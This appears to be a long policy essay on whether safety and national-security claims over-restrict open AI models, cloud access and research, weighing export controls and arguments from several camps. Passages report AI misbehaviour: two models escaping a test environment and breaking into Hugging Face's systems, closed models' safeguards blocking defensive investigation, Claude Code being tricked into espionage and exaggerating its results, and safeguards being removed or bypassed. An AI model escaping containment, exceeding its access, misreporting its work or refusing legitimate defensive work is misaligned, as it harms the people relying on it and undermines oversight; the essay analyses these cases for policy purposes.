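# Over-securitisation of civilian AI: are safety and security concerns used to restrict open models, cloud services and scientific exchange?

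## What it means to treat civilian AI as a security matter

Governments treat civilian AI as a security matter when they cite safety or national security to limit who may download a model, rent the computers that run it or do research with foreign colleagues. The dispute is over whether these limits address real dangers or restrict ordinary civilian activity without good cause. Companies, universities and private individuals use the affected systems for everyday work such as programming, translation and weather forecasting. Critics say governments have extended security powers to areas where there is little danger, sometimes to the benefit of domestic firms. Defenders reply that the same systems can help an attacker break into a computer network, and that governments must act before that happens.

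China also makes the critics' complaint in its diplomacy. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described this as a longstanding Chinese objection. China has an obvious stake in it, because American-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced technology out of its reach. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering their own limits on foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interpreted this as a wish for the same kind of control that Washington has. China can have a stake in the objection and still be right, but a test for overreach has to produce the same result whoever is complaining.

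### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a security threat so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. It took its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde. The idea starts from the observation that saying something can also be a way of doing it, as when a person gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* that "security" works in the same way, because an official who calls a development a security problem thereby claims a special right to use whatever means will block it.

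Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) breaks securitisation into parts. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something worth protecting, which scholars call the referent object. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. The actor then asks for emergency measures that the usual rules would not allow. Finally, an audience, which may be the public or a small circle of officials, has to accept the claim. Until it does, the actor has only made a "securitising move".

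Suppose a minister tells parliament that a hostile army will use an AI model to shut down the power grid, and asks for an immediate ban on foreign users. The minister is the actor, the country is the referent object, and the ban is the emergency measure. If parliament passes the ban without its usual hearings, the securitisation has succeeded, even if the model could not affect a power grid.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, applied this vocabulary to AI after the US Commerce Secretary ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. RUSI accepted that the most capable systems deserve some security attention, but worried that a few officials and firms increasingly decide who may use a model, when and on what terms, by criteria that outsiders cannot see.

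However, much of what governments do about AI involves no dramatic declaration. A second tradition, the Paris School, focuses on routine administration. Its central figure, Didier Bigo, argued that security need not be about survival or urgency, and that ordinary decisions by bureaucrats and security professionals can create a sense of danger and then manage it. An office that adds a form, a database check or a waiting period for researchers of certain nationalities may affect more people than a speech does. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, found each tradition incomplete without the other. The Copenhagen account covers only dramatic moments and misses the gradual tightening of restrictions. Bigo's account does not easily explain sudden change, and offers little help in telling a security practice from other administration. Bourbeau allowed for two sequences. A speech may start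 the process and routine then entrench it, or officials may build the routine first and a speech may later legitimise it. The second sequence matters for AI because a reader who looks only for speeches will notice the restrictions only after they have become routine.

Security treatment also varies in degree, from safety margins that a regulator can adjust to secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 texts on AI by US government bodies, technical organisations and news media. Some of the government texts named an adversary and called for exceptional action. Others discussed risk, meaning conditions that might lead to harm, and proposed precautions within ordinary regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI belonged mostly to the risk group, and its most common labels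 were risk (42%) and regulation (20%). Two texts used no security language of either kind. The sample cannot show how often officials treat AI as a threat, because the study used only government documents that already discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

### Comparing the measure with the danger

Identifying securitisation doesn't show whether a danger is real, and the theory's founders intended this. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde declined to look behind a security claim "to decide whether it is really a threat", in a passage that the security scholar Rita Floyd quotes against them in *Security and the Environment*. They studied how such claims win acceptance. Showing that someone has securitised AI is therefore not in itself a criticism, since a government that treats an approaching epidemic as an emergency has securitised it too. The Copenhagen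 scholars did think securitisation was usually bad, because it shuts down debate and provokes rivals, but Floyd answered that this depends on who benefits and what would have happened otherwise.

Floyd later drew up conditions for justified securitisation, modelled on just war theory, and summarises them in *Symposium introduction*. They require an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something that deserves protection. The actor must sincerely intend to protect it, the expected good must exceed the expected harm, and securitising must be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. The conditions also limit the measures themselves, which should address only the threat that prompted them, do as little harm as possible and respect basic rights, and must end once the threat has gone.

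This list adds a comparison that the original theory lacked, between the security treatment and the evidence of danger. Over-securitisation is security treatment that goes further than that evidence supports, in scope, severity or duration. A rule's scope is too wide if the evidence concerns a model's skill at attacking computer networks but the rule also covers translation software. A rule is too severe if it bans something that a reporting requirement would have made safe. It lasts too long if it stays in force after the capability it restricts has become available everywhere.

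The definition is less strict than Floyd's conditions in one respect. It does not require a threat to survival, because a modest danger can justify a modest restriction. Floyd does require one, and allowed that perhaps no real case has ever met the full set of conditions. Requiring a threat to survival may be right for a war, but it is far too strict for a rule that makes an exporter fill in a form, and nearly every trade control in the world would fail that test.

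Two difficulties remain. In the same symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader pointed out that officials often deny they are securitising anything, and may therefore reject the test as well as the verdict. The second difficulty is that governments keep some of the evidence secret. An executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI relies on a classified threshold, so outsiders can see the measure but not the danger they are supposed to compare it with. Even people who agree on every published fact may disagree in good faith about how much proof a government needs before it acts against an unlikely but very large harm. The comparison may also show that a government is doing too little about a danger for which the evidence is good.

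### Safety, national security and protectionism

People often use the same name for three different reasons to restrict AI. Safety is about harm from the system itself, such as a medical chatbot that gives wrong doses. National security is about harm from adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service that uses a model to find weaknesses in a water company's computers. Protectionism means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition, whatever reason the government gives.

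A single rule can rest on safety, security and commercial motives at once. A health regulator may support banning a foreign chatbot from public hospitals because it makes mistakes, an intelligence agency because patient records would travel abroad, and a local software firm because it wants the contract. The regulator's concern calls for test results, and the agency's for some account of who could get at the records and how. The firm's reason would still apply if the chatbot were accurate and perfectly secure.

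In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors, but an attacker who alters the message can simply recompute it. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. By "security", though, they mean protecting an AI system from attackers, while governments that invoke national security usually mean protecting the country from people who use the system. A model can be well defended against hackers and still be useful to a hostile state that pays for an account.

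Official language blurs these lines further. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem, and Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) scored how much more often words appear near "safety" than chance would produce in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The highest-scoring word was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Part of this difference must come from the choice of documents, since a product law like the EU's AI Act will mention health more than a diplomatic declaration does. Even so, governments that sign the same statement on AI safety can have different concerns in mind, such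 as faulty products or public order.

Protectionism is the hardest of the three to observe because nobody announces it. Floyd's earlier book suggests one way to detect it. If a government's actions match what it said about the threat, Floyd infers that it meant to protect the thing it named. If they do not match, the likelier beneficiary is the actor that raised the alarm, which Floyd calls "agent benefiting" securitisation. Floyd's example was environmental security under President Clinton, where in Floyd's account talk of a grave threat led to little matching action and mainly served the administration itself. In AI, the beneficiary to look for would often be a domestic industry. Benefit alone is weak evidence of protectionism, however, because banning a foreign product that really is dangerous also helps local competitors.

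### Why "civilian" settles so little

Civilian and military AI overlap, and export law has long had a term for items with both kinds of use. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The EAR also cover some purely commercial items with no obvious military use, as the University of Washington's *Dual-Use* explains to the university's researchers.

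The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to a machine tool, because a user can put the AI to a different use by typing a different request, without rebuilding anything. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model and some added software. The model was a civilian product by any ordinary description. The word "civilian" therefore describes a user or a use, and applies only loosely to a model.

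Civilian sectors can also fall under security law. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) groups civilian nuclear power, aviation, certain life-science research and the development of the most advanced AI as "security-critical", meaning that they pose extreme risks to national security. Under its proposal, developers would prepare a "national security case" before releasing a model, report incidents to a government agency afterwards, and revise their procedures with the agency's help. It does not propose a ban on foreigners. Aviation has operated under heavy security rules for decades and remains open to nearly everyone. Whether AI can do the same depends a good deal on how people access it.

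### Downloaded, hosted and rented

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a hosted service. Users send requests over the internet to the company's machines, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes the difference as one of control, which developers give up when they release the weights. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* stresses that, as a result, users can easily remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the weights after release.

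Those facts explain why, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, many policymakers favour closed models as safer, but they do not show how dangerous any particular open model is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. When a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a release is responsible, each is therefore applying their own criteria.

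The claim that anyone can run an open model also needs a qualification, because some are far too large for a personal computer's memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. Many users of such a model will therefore rent a cloud company's chips. This is a form of remote access, the use of chips or models over a network without taking possession of them. Laws written for shipments are awkward to apply to remote access because the hardware never moves.

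### The basic tools of export control

Under export controls, an exporter must obtain a government licence before transferring certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. According to a BIS brochure for new exporters, whether a transaction needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes guidance under which sending advanced chips requires a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a listed country, such as China, even if the recipient operates elsewhere.

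An export need not cross a border. If a laboratory in California releases controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national, American law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. A change in trade policy can therefore alter what a foreign employee in the United States may work on. In May 2025 BIS suspended some companies' China-related licences. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) cites an anonymous trade consultant who said that deemed export licences were among them.

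BIS can also restrict a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that named transactions now need a licence. According to Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), the letter also sets out how BIS will review applications, in some cases with a presumption of denial, and a company that proceeds without the licence breaks the law. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that letters can cover previously uncontrolled items, and that chip companies received some in 2022 before the public rule of that October. The advantage is speed, since a published proposal would give buyers time to stock up. The lawyer in the report objected that the letters do not treat every company equally. The letters fit Bigo's account of clerks better than the Copenhagen account, because a private letter has no public audience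 to persuade.

The US Export Administration Regulations contain a large exclusion for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting on a public website counts as publication, and so does submitting a manuscript or an algorithm to a journal with the intention of making it public. The exclusion protects open science and also appears to cover model weights that a developer posts online for anyone to download, though a licence that forbids users to redistribute them might raise doubts.

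American export law can more easily cover a closed model that a company serves to customers it has checked than an open model that it has released to everyone. The exemption for published material has exceptions, which show how lawmakers might narrow it. Some published encryption software is still controlled. So are computer files for producing a gun, or its frame or receiver, if they are posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception covers only files of this kind, not other published information about firearms. A comparable exception for AI would have to specify which model abilities it covers.

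## The case that security claims are being stretched

Four groups say that governments are over-securitising AI: advocates of open models, researchers who study the thresholds in export rules, critics of concentrated power, and a bloc of governments led by China. Some think the danger is small, while others think it is real but the rules fail to address it. They would not all accept the same remedy.

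### Advocates of open models

The argument for open models is largely about the burden of proof. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) proposed that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less costly measures could not reduce. The evidence would have to meet "a minimum threshold of confidence". Brooks counts confidence as part of risk, alongside the probability of a harm and its size. On this view, an official who uses years of accident records to put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand has a much better case for a restriction than one who guesses the same figure.

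Brooks also argues that the burden of uncertain rules falls mainly on open developers. Unlike an open developer, a company that keeps its weights has enough control over their use to comply with a licensing or liability rule. Exempting models below some cost or compute threshold only postpones the problem, because open models eventually cross it, as Brooks says they already have in the EU. Restricting the model is also only one way to stop an attack. A fertiliser seller can refuse a suspicious order, and a software company can fix the flaw the attacker meant to use.

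Brooks concedes that open release carries extra risks and would accept compulsory outside testing beforehand, but does not specify how much confidence is enough. Brooks previously led public policy at Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, and so comes from the part of the industry that such rules affect most. The essay's premise that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is also outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could carry out multi-step attacks on its own.

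After Mythos, advocates needed an argument that did not depend on models being weak. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that closing a model does not contain its capabilities. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same codebases by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street argues that if people can get a capability another way, restricting one model mainly determines who can use that capability easily. The restriction also drives users to other suppliers. One day after the US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the leading American ones at about a fifth of the cost.

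The Vidoc and Aisle results should be read with some caution because both firms worked on code in which Mythos had already found flaws, and a search is easier when you know there is something to find. The results also don't show that open models are harmless. If these models can match Mythos, they can help attackers too, and R Street reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls. The remaining argument is about effectiveness, since even a real danger does not justify a burdensome rule that fails to reduce it.

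*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) says that calls in Washington to restrict Chinese models cite national security "with little to no supporting evidence". It compares a ban with the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices at home while Chinese makers came to dominate markets elsewhere. It also describes how an open model helped defenders in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one, so the company used a version of the open model GLM-5.2 instead. One incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, and Brookings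 does not examine the security claims it dismisses.

### Gupta and Reddie's "LLM Mirage"

Some critics want to control dangerous AI but think the US government uses the wrong criterion to identify it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues against the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

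Their argument about measurement goes as follows:

1. The government wants to prevent particular harms, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological and chemical weapons.
2. Those harms depend on what a system can do, who uses it and how, all of which are hard to measure. Officials can count chips and operations much more easily, and research had shown that models improve predictably with scale. Compute therefore became the trigger for regulation.
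3. Developers can build capable or dangerous systems without much compute. Tencent and DeepSeek trained leading models on chips that complied with American export controls. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. A dataset of Chinese origin, Zhousidun, serves to train a model that picks out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.
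4. A compute threshold therefore misses some dangerous systems and catches some harmless ones.

The examples support only half of the last step, because all of them are systems that the thresholds missed. They suggest too little control over small specialised models. Supporting a charge of over-securitisation would take an example of a harmless model that a threshold caught, and Gupta and Reddie name none. Mythos also fits poorly with their claim that specialised systems matter most in a conflict between great powers, because it acquired its hacking ability as a general-purpose frontier model.

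They have a separate argument about politics:

1. The US government never settled on a definition of the "weaponisation" that its rules were supposed to prevent.
2. Without a definition, nobody has to show that a danger has grown before tightening a threshold, or that it has shrunk before loosening one.
3. The rules apply to chips and data centres, which are very large investments. Debate therefore turns easily to competitiveness, and the firms that own the infrastructure have the most influence over it.
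4. Thresholds then move with industrial interests, while officials go on describing them as security measures.

Critics' main evidence is a series of US decisions in 2025. In January the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights. Within four months, under a new administration, the department said it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

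Both later decisions loosened the rules. The original framework may have gone too far, but the government may equally have given up a justified control because it was expensive. Gupta and Reddie would answer that nobody can tell which, since the government never specified the danger, and the sequence of decisions supports them on that point.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy becoming stricter. In its account, early proposals to control compute aimed to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but American policy then narrowed to slowing China's progress. In April 2025 the US government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls. This is better evidence that security claims are being stretched. However, the essay also relies on an unsupported claim that China's leading AI developers have "little or no links to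 China's military".

Gupta and Reddie would replace the thresholds with tests of what systems can do. They define an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it could immediately do either, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not count. The evidence would come from government-run benchmarks that involve independent researchers. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export an advanced capability would have to show that it did not materially increase risk.

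This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks would put it on the government. The definition is also wide, covering psychological harm from propaganda and systems that optimise military logistics, so a determined regulator could use it to reach more civilian AI than a compute threshold does. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the benchmarks, and that central testing could favour whoever has the best access to it. Their funders include the US Defense Department and an industrial alliance programme at Berkeley.

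### Critics of concentrated power

A restriction can address a real danger and still give someone too much power. Whoever controls access gains leverage over everyone who wants it, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies this point to both companies and countries. The June order against Mythos and Fable, the more restricted version that Anthropic had just released to the public, came after an open dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Stimson finds it understandable that people worried the government was using safety tools to discipline an uncooperative company. The order also showed foreign governments that Washington could cut them off at will, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

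Companies that control access have a similar power over their users. When a request to Fable touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's system passed it to an older model and told the user. The system also passed on requests that looked like distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but at first it did so without telling anyone. AI researchers objected, and within two days of Fable's release Anthropic had apologised and made the switch visible.

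Stimson also doubts that limits on access gain much time. It cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concludes that an open model with Mythos's abilities would appear within a year. It would rather the effort went into repairing vulnerable software, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cyber defence agency's budget for 2027.

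The evidence of a political motive is mostly the order of events. There was also an ordinary security reason, since Amazon had just warned the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. But the argument doesn't require proof of bad faith, because leverage exists whether or not anyone has abused it. Stimson allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so the disagreement narrows to how long such measures should last and who should supervise them.

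### China and the developing countries

The Chinese government was raising its objection at the United Nations before chatbots became a diplomatic issue. It submitted the General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), which passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The 78 countries in favour were well under half of the UN's 193 members.

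In a 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly noted with concern "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and urged governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. The resolution grew out of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which aim to stop the weapons from spreading without cutting countries off from peaceful technology. It contains no mention of AI and does not specify who decides when a restriction is undue.

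The Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson connected the resolution with the rapid development of AI, condemned the abuse of export controls and described support for it as strong, though the report includes no vote count. A separate committee vote in November 2026 gives a rough idea of how governments divide over AI itself. A draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

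China's most careful statement of its position is its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024). The ministry accepts that every state may control dual-use exports as necessary, and objects only to undue restrictions. "A certain country", evidently the United States, had pointed out that its controls affect less than one percent of world trade and that it refuses only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that this one percent is the most advanced technology, which is a fair point, because a share of trade is a poor measure of how much a country needs the goods. It adds that most refused applications come from developing countries, but gives no figures.

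The Chinese texts on AI make the same complaint with varying force. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) claims equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their social system, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is milder. It calls for fewer technology barriers and an open flow of "non-sensitive" resources, a qualifier that lets any government, including China's, withhold what it considers sensitive. President Xi was more direct in July 2026. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) urged governments to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control before complaining that security was being overstretched. China therefore officially holds that AI is dangerous enough to need controls, but that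 one country should not put its own security above everyone else's.

ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* identifies China's own access to AI as one aim of the 2023 initiative. Chinese companies also want users abroad, and Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Xi's speech came with offers of 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries had just joined China in founding an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Some of China's partners have other motives. The UN General Assembly's record of the 2024 draft lists 28 sponsors, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which were all under Western sanctions at the time. Beijing has also been considering limits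 on its own models, as noted earlier.

Developing countries also have a case that does not depend on China's sincerity. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI runs on. A country without such hardware cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to local needs. If countries lose that option, Gomes expects them to depend more on foreign services and to make more use of informal channels that nobody monitors. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, admits that the same downloads let people remove safeguards, and regards the benefit and the danger as inseparable. Gomes proposes building verification into the chips, under an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In some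 respects that would be more intrusive than an export licence.

### The premises behind each argument

The case for open models holds only if, when a government makes its rule, the evidence of added danger is weak or the same capability is so easy to get elsewhere that the rule achieves little. It also assumes, though Brooks doesn't say so, that governments can safely wait for better evidence. Waiting is the wrong policy if the first convincing evidence is a disaster and nobody can recall the weights.

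Gupta and Reddie need to show that compute is a worse guide to danger than the tests they would replace it with, and that those tests are harder for firms with a stake in the results to manipulate. Even that would show only that the rules are badly targeted. To show that security claims reach too far into civilian AI, they would need evidence that harmless systems fall above the compute threshold.

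Stimson's argument could hold even if every official warning were accurate. It rests on the assumption that those who control access face too few checks on how they use that control, so giving restrictions an expiry date and independent review would address much of it. Its preference for resilience also depends on defenders being able to repair software quickly enough to make wide access tolerable.

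The diplomatic objection rests on the principle that all states have an equal claim to civilian technology. It also depends on whether exporters can tell civilian from military recipients well enough to honour that claim, which is difficult with general-purpose models. Because China has a stake in the objection, other governments have reason to ask whether Beijing would accept the same limits on its own export controls.

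## The case that the restrictions answer real dangers

Brooks would let governments restrict a powerful open model only once they had reasonably firm evidence of danger. This rule is sensible if a government that has left a dangerous model unrestricted can correct that mistake when the evidence arrives. Defenders of restrictions reply that it often can't, because copies of a model spread quickly and attackers move faster than investigators. They also worry about hostile states evading the rules and about relying on a rival country's technology. These concerns support different measures, and a government can easily use a good argument for one restriction to justify another.

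### Nobody can recall published weights

If a hosted model turns out to help people do something dangerous, its developer can retrain it, block certain requests or switch it off. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one still has it and can pass it on. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, describes this as having "no undo button".

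Safeguards don't solve the problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the three CFG researchers, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reported that Hugging Face hosted thousands of models whose safeguards had all been deliberately removed. There were hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, an open model whose release OpenAI had delayed in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Licences are weak protection too. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

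These dangers are a good reason to test a model before releasing it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training a copy to carry out malicious tasks, to see how much harm other people could do with it. The company released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available.

However, a regulator also needs evidence about what a particular model can do, because a translation model, for example, does not become dangerous just because nobody can recall it. The argument also gives little support to restricting models that are already public, since blocking downloads in one country leaves the copies elsewhere, including any that attackers have saved. A government has to act before publication, and it can do that only with developers it has power over.

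### Acting before the harm is documented

Attackers can use a new capability as soon as it appears. If a government waits for documented harm before acting, they can keep using it while victims notice the attacks, investigators work out how they happened, and officials write a rule. *Beyond the Binary* made this argument in July 2025, though it acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. It warned against treating that absence as evidence of safety, because without systematic tracking people may learn that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it.

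The espionage campaign that RUSI cites provided an example within months, though it involved a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the company detected the operation in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

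People chose the targets and tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. The AI did 80–90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example from Anthropic's full report, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. Anthropic also found that the model's output often exaggerated its results and sometimes listed passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check it.

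Outside experts had doubts about the report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other organisations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. Murray also suggested that the model's unreliability might explain the low success rate. Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* thought AI agents were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

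The missing technical detail is still a fair complaint, but the doubts about what AI can do are now harder to defend. In October 2026, suspected AI-agent attacks hit 16 South Korean financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). The same month, the security company CrowdStrike found a China-linked group using DeepSeek and another commercial model for espionage (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). The group targeted more than 200 organisations and got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). A government that had asked for better proof in November 2025 would have got it within a year, partly from attacks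 that harmed Korean bank customers.

It is less clear which restriction would have helped. The 2025 attackers used a model running on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could notice them and ban their accounts over the following ten days. No company could have done that for a copy running on the attackers' own machines, so the case gives some support to keeping the most dangerous capabilities behind a hosted service. But hosting did not prevent a state-backed group from using the model. The most direct lesson is that companies should monitor their services and report what they find.

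The Korean attacks are even harder to cover with a single rule. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, lists two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and an American one, Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably used DeepSeek through a company that resells online access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If so, a ban on downloading weights would not have stopped the attacker from using the model.

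Korean regulators also found security gaps, including missing software updates, at 130 of the 555 financial firms they inspected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that earlier AI-run campaigns exploited similarly familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government can require firms to fix such weaknesses without proving anything about AI.

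The timing argument also has no natural limit, because "we cannot wait for proof" applies to any harm an official can imagine. Weighing the harm of a mistaken restriction can limit it. If a government delays a harmless model for three months, people lose three months of its use. An indefinite ban can deprive them of far more, and once it is in force, officials have little reason to look for evidence that would end it. The argument therefore best supports short delays, with someone responsible for gathering evidence in the meantime. It is also stronger for open models than for hosted ones, because a company can still withdraw a hosted model if evidence shows it is dangerous.

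### Rivals can rent chips and learn from other models

American chip controls are meant to slow China's most advanced AI work by limiting its computing power. Their defenders say the controls address a real danger but have too many gaps. Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, made this case to a US Senate committee in June 2026 in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith told senators that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

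A Chinese company that cannot legally buy the best chips can still rent them through the cloud in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even Virginia. The chips never enter China, but the company gets most of the benefit. It can also buy chips from smugglers. Estimates of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

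Distillation requires no access to a rival's chips or weights and saves much of the cost of developing the same abilities independently. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reported that in April 2026 the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale. A House committee made a similar accusation that month and also alleged chip smuggling, according to *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026).

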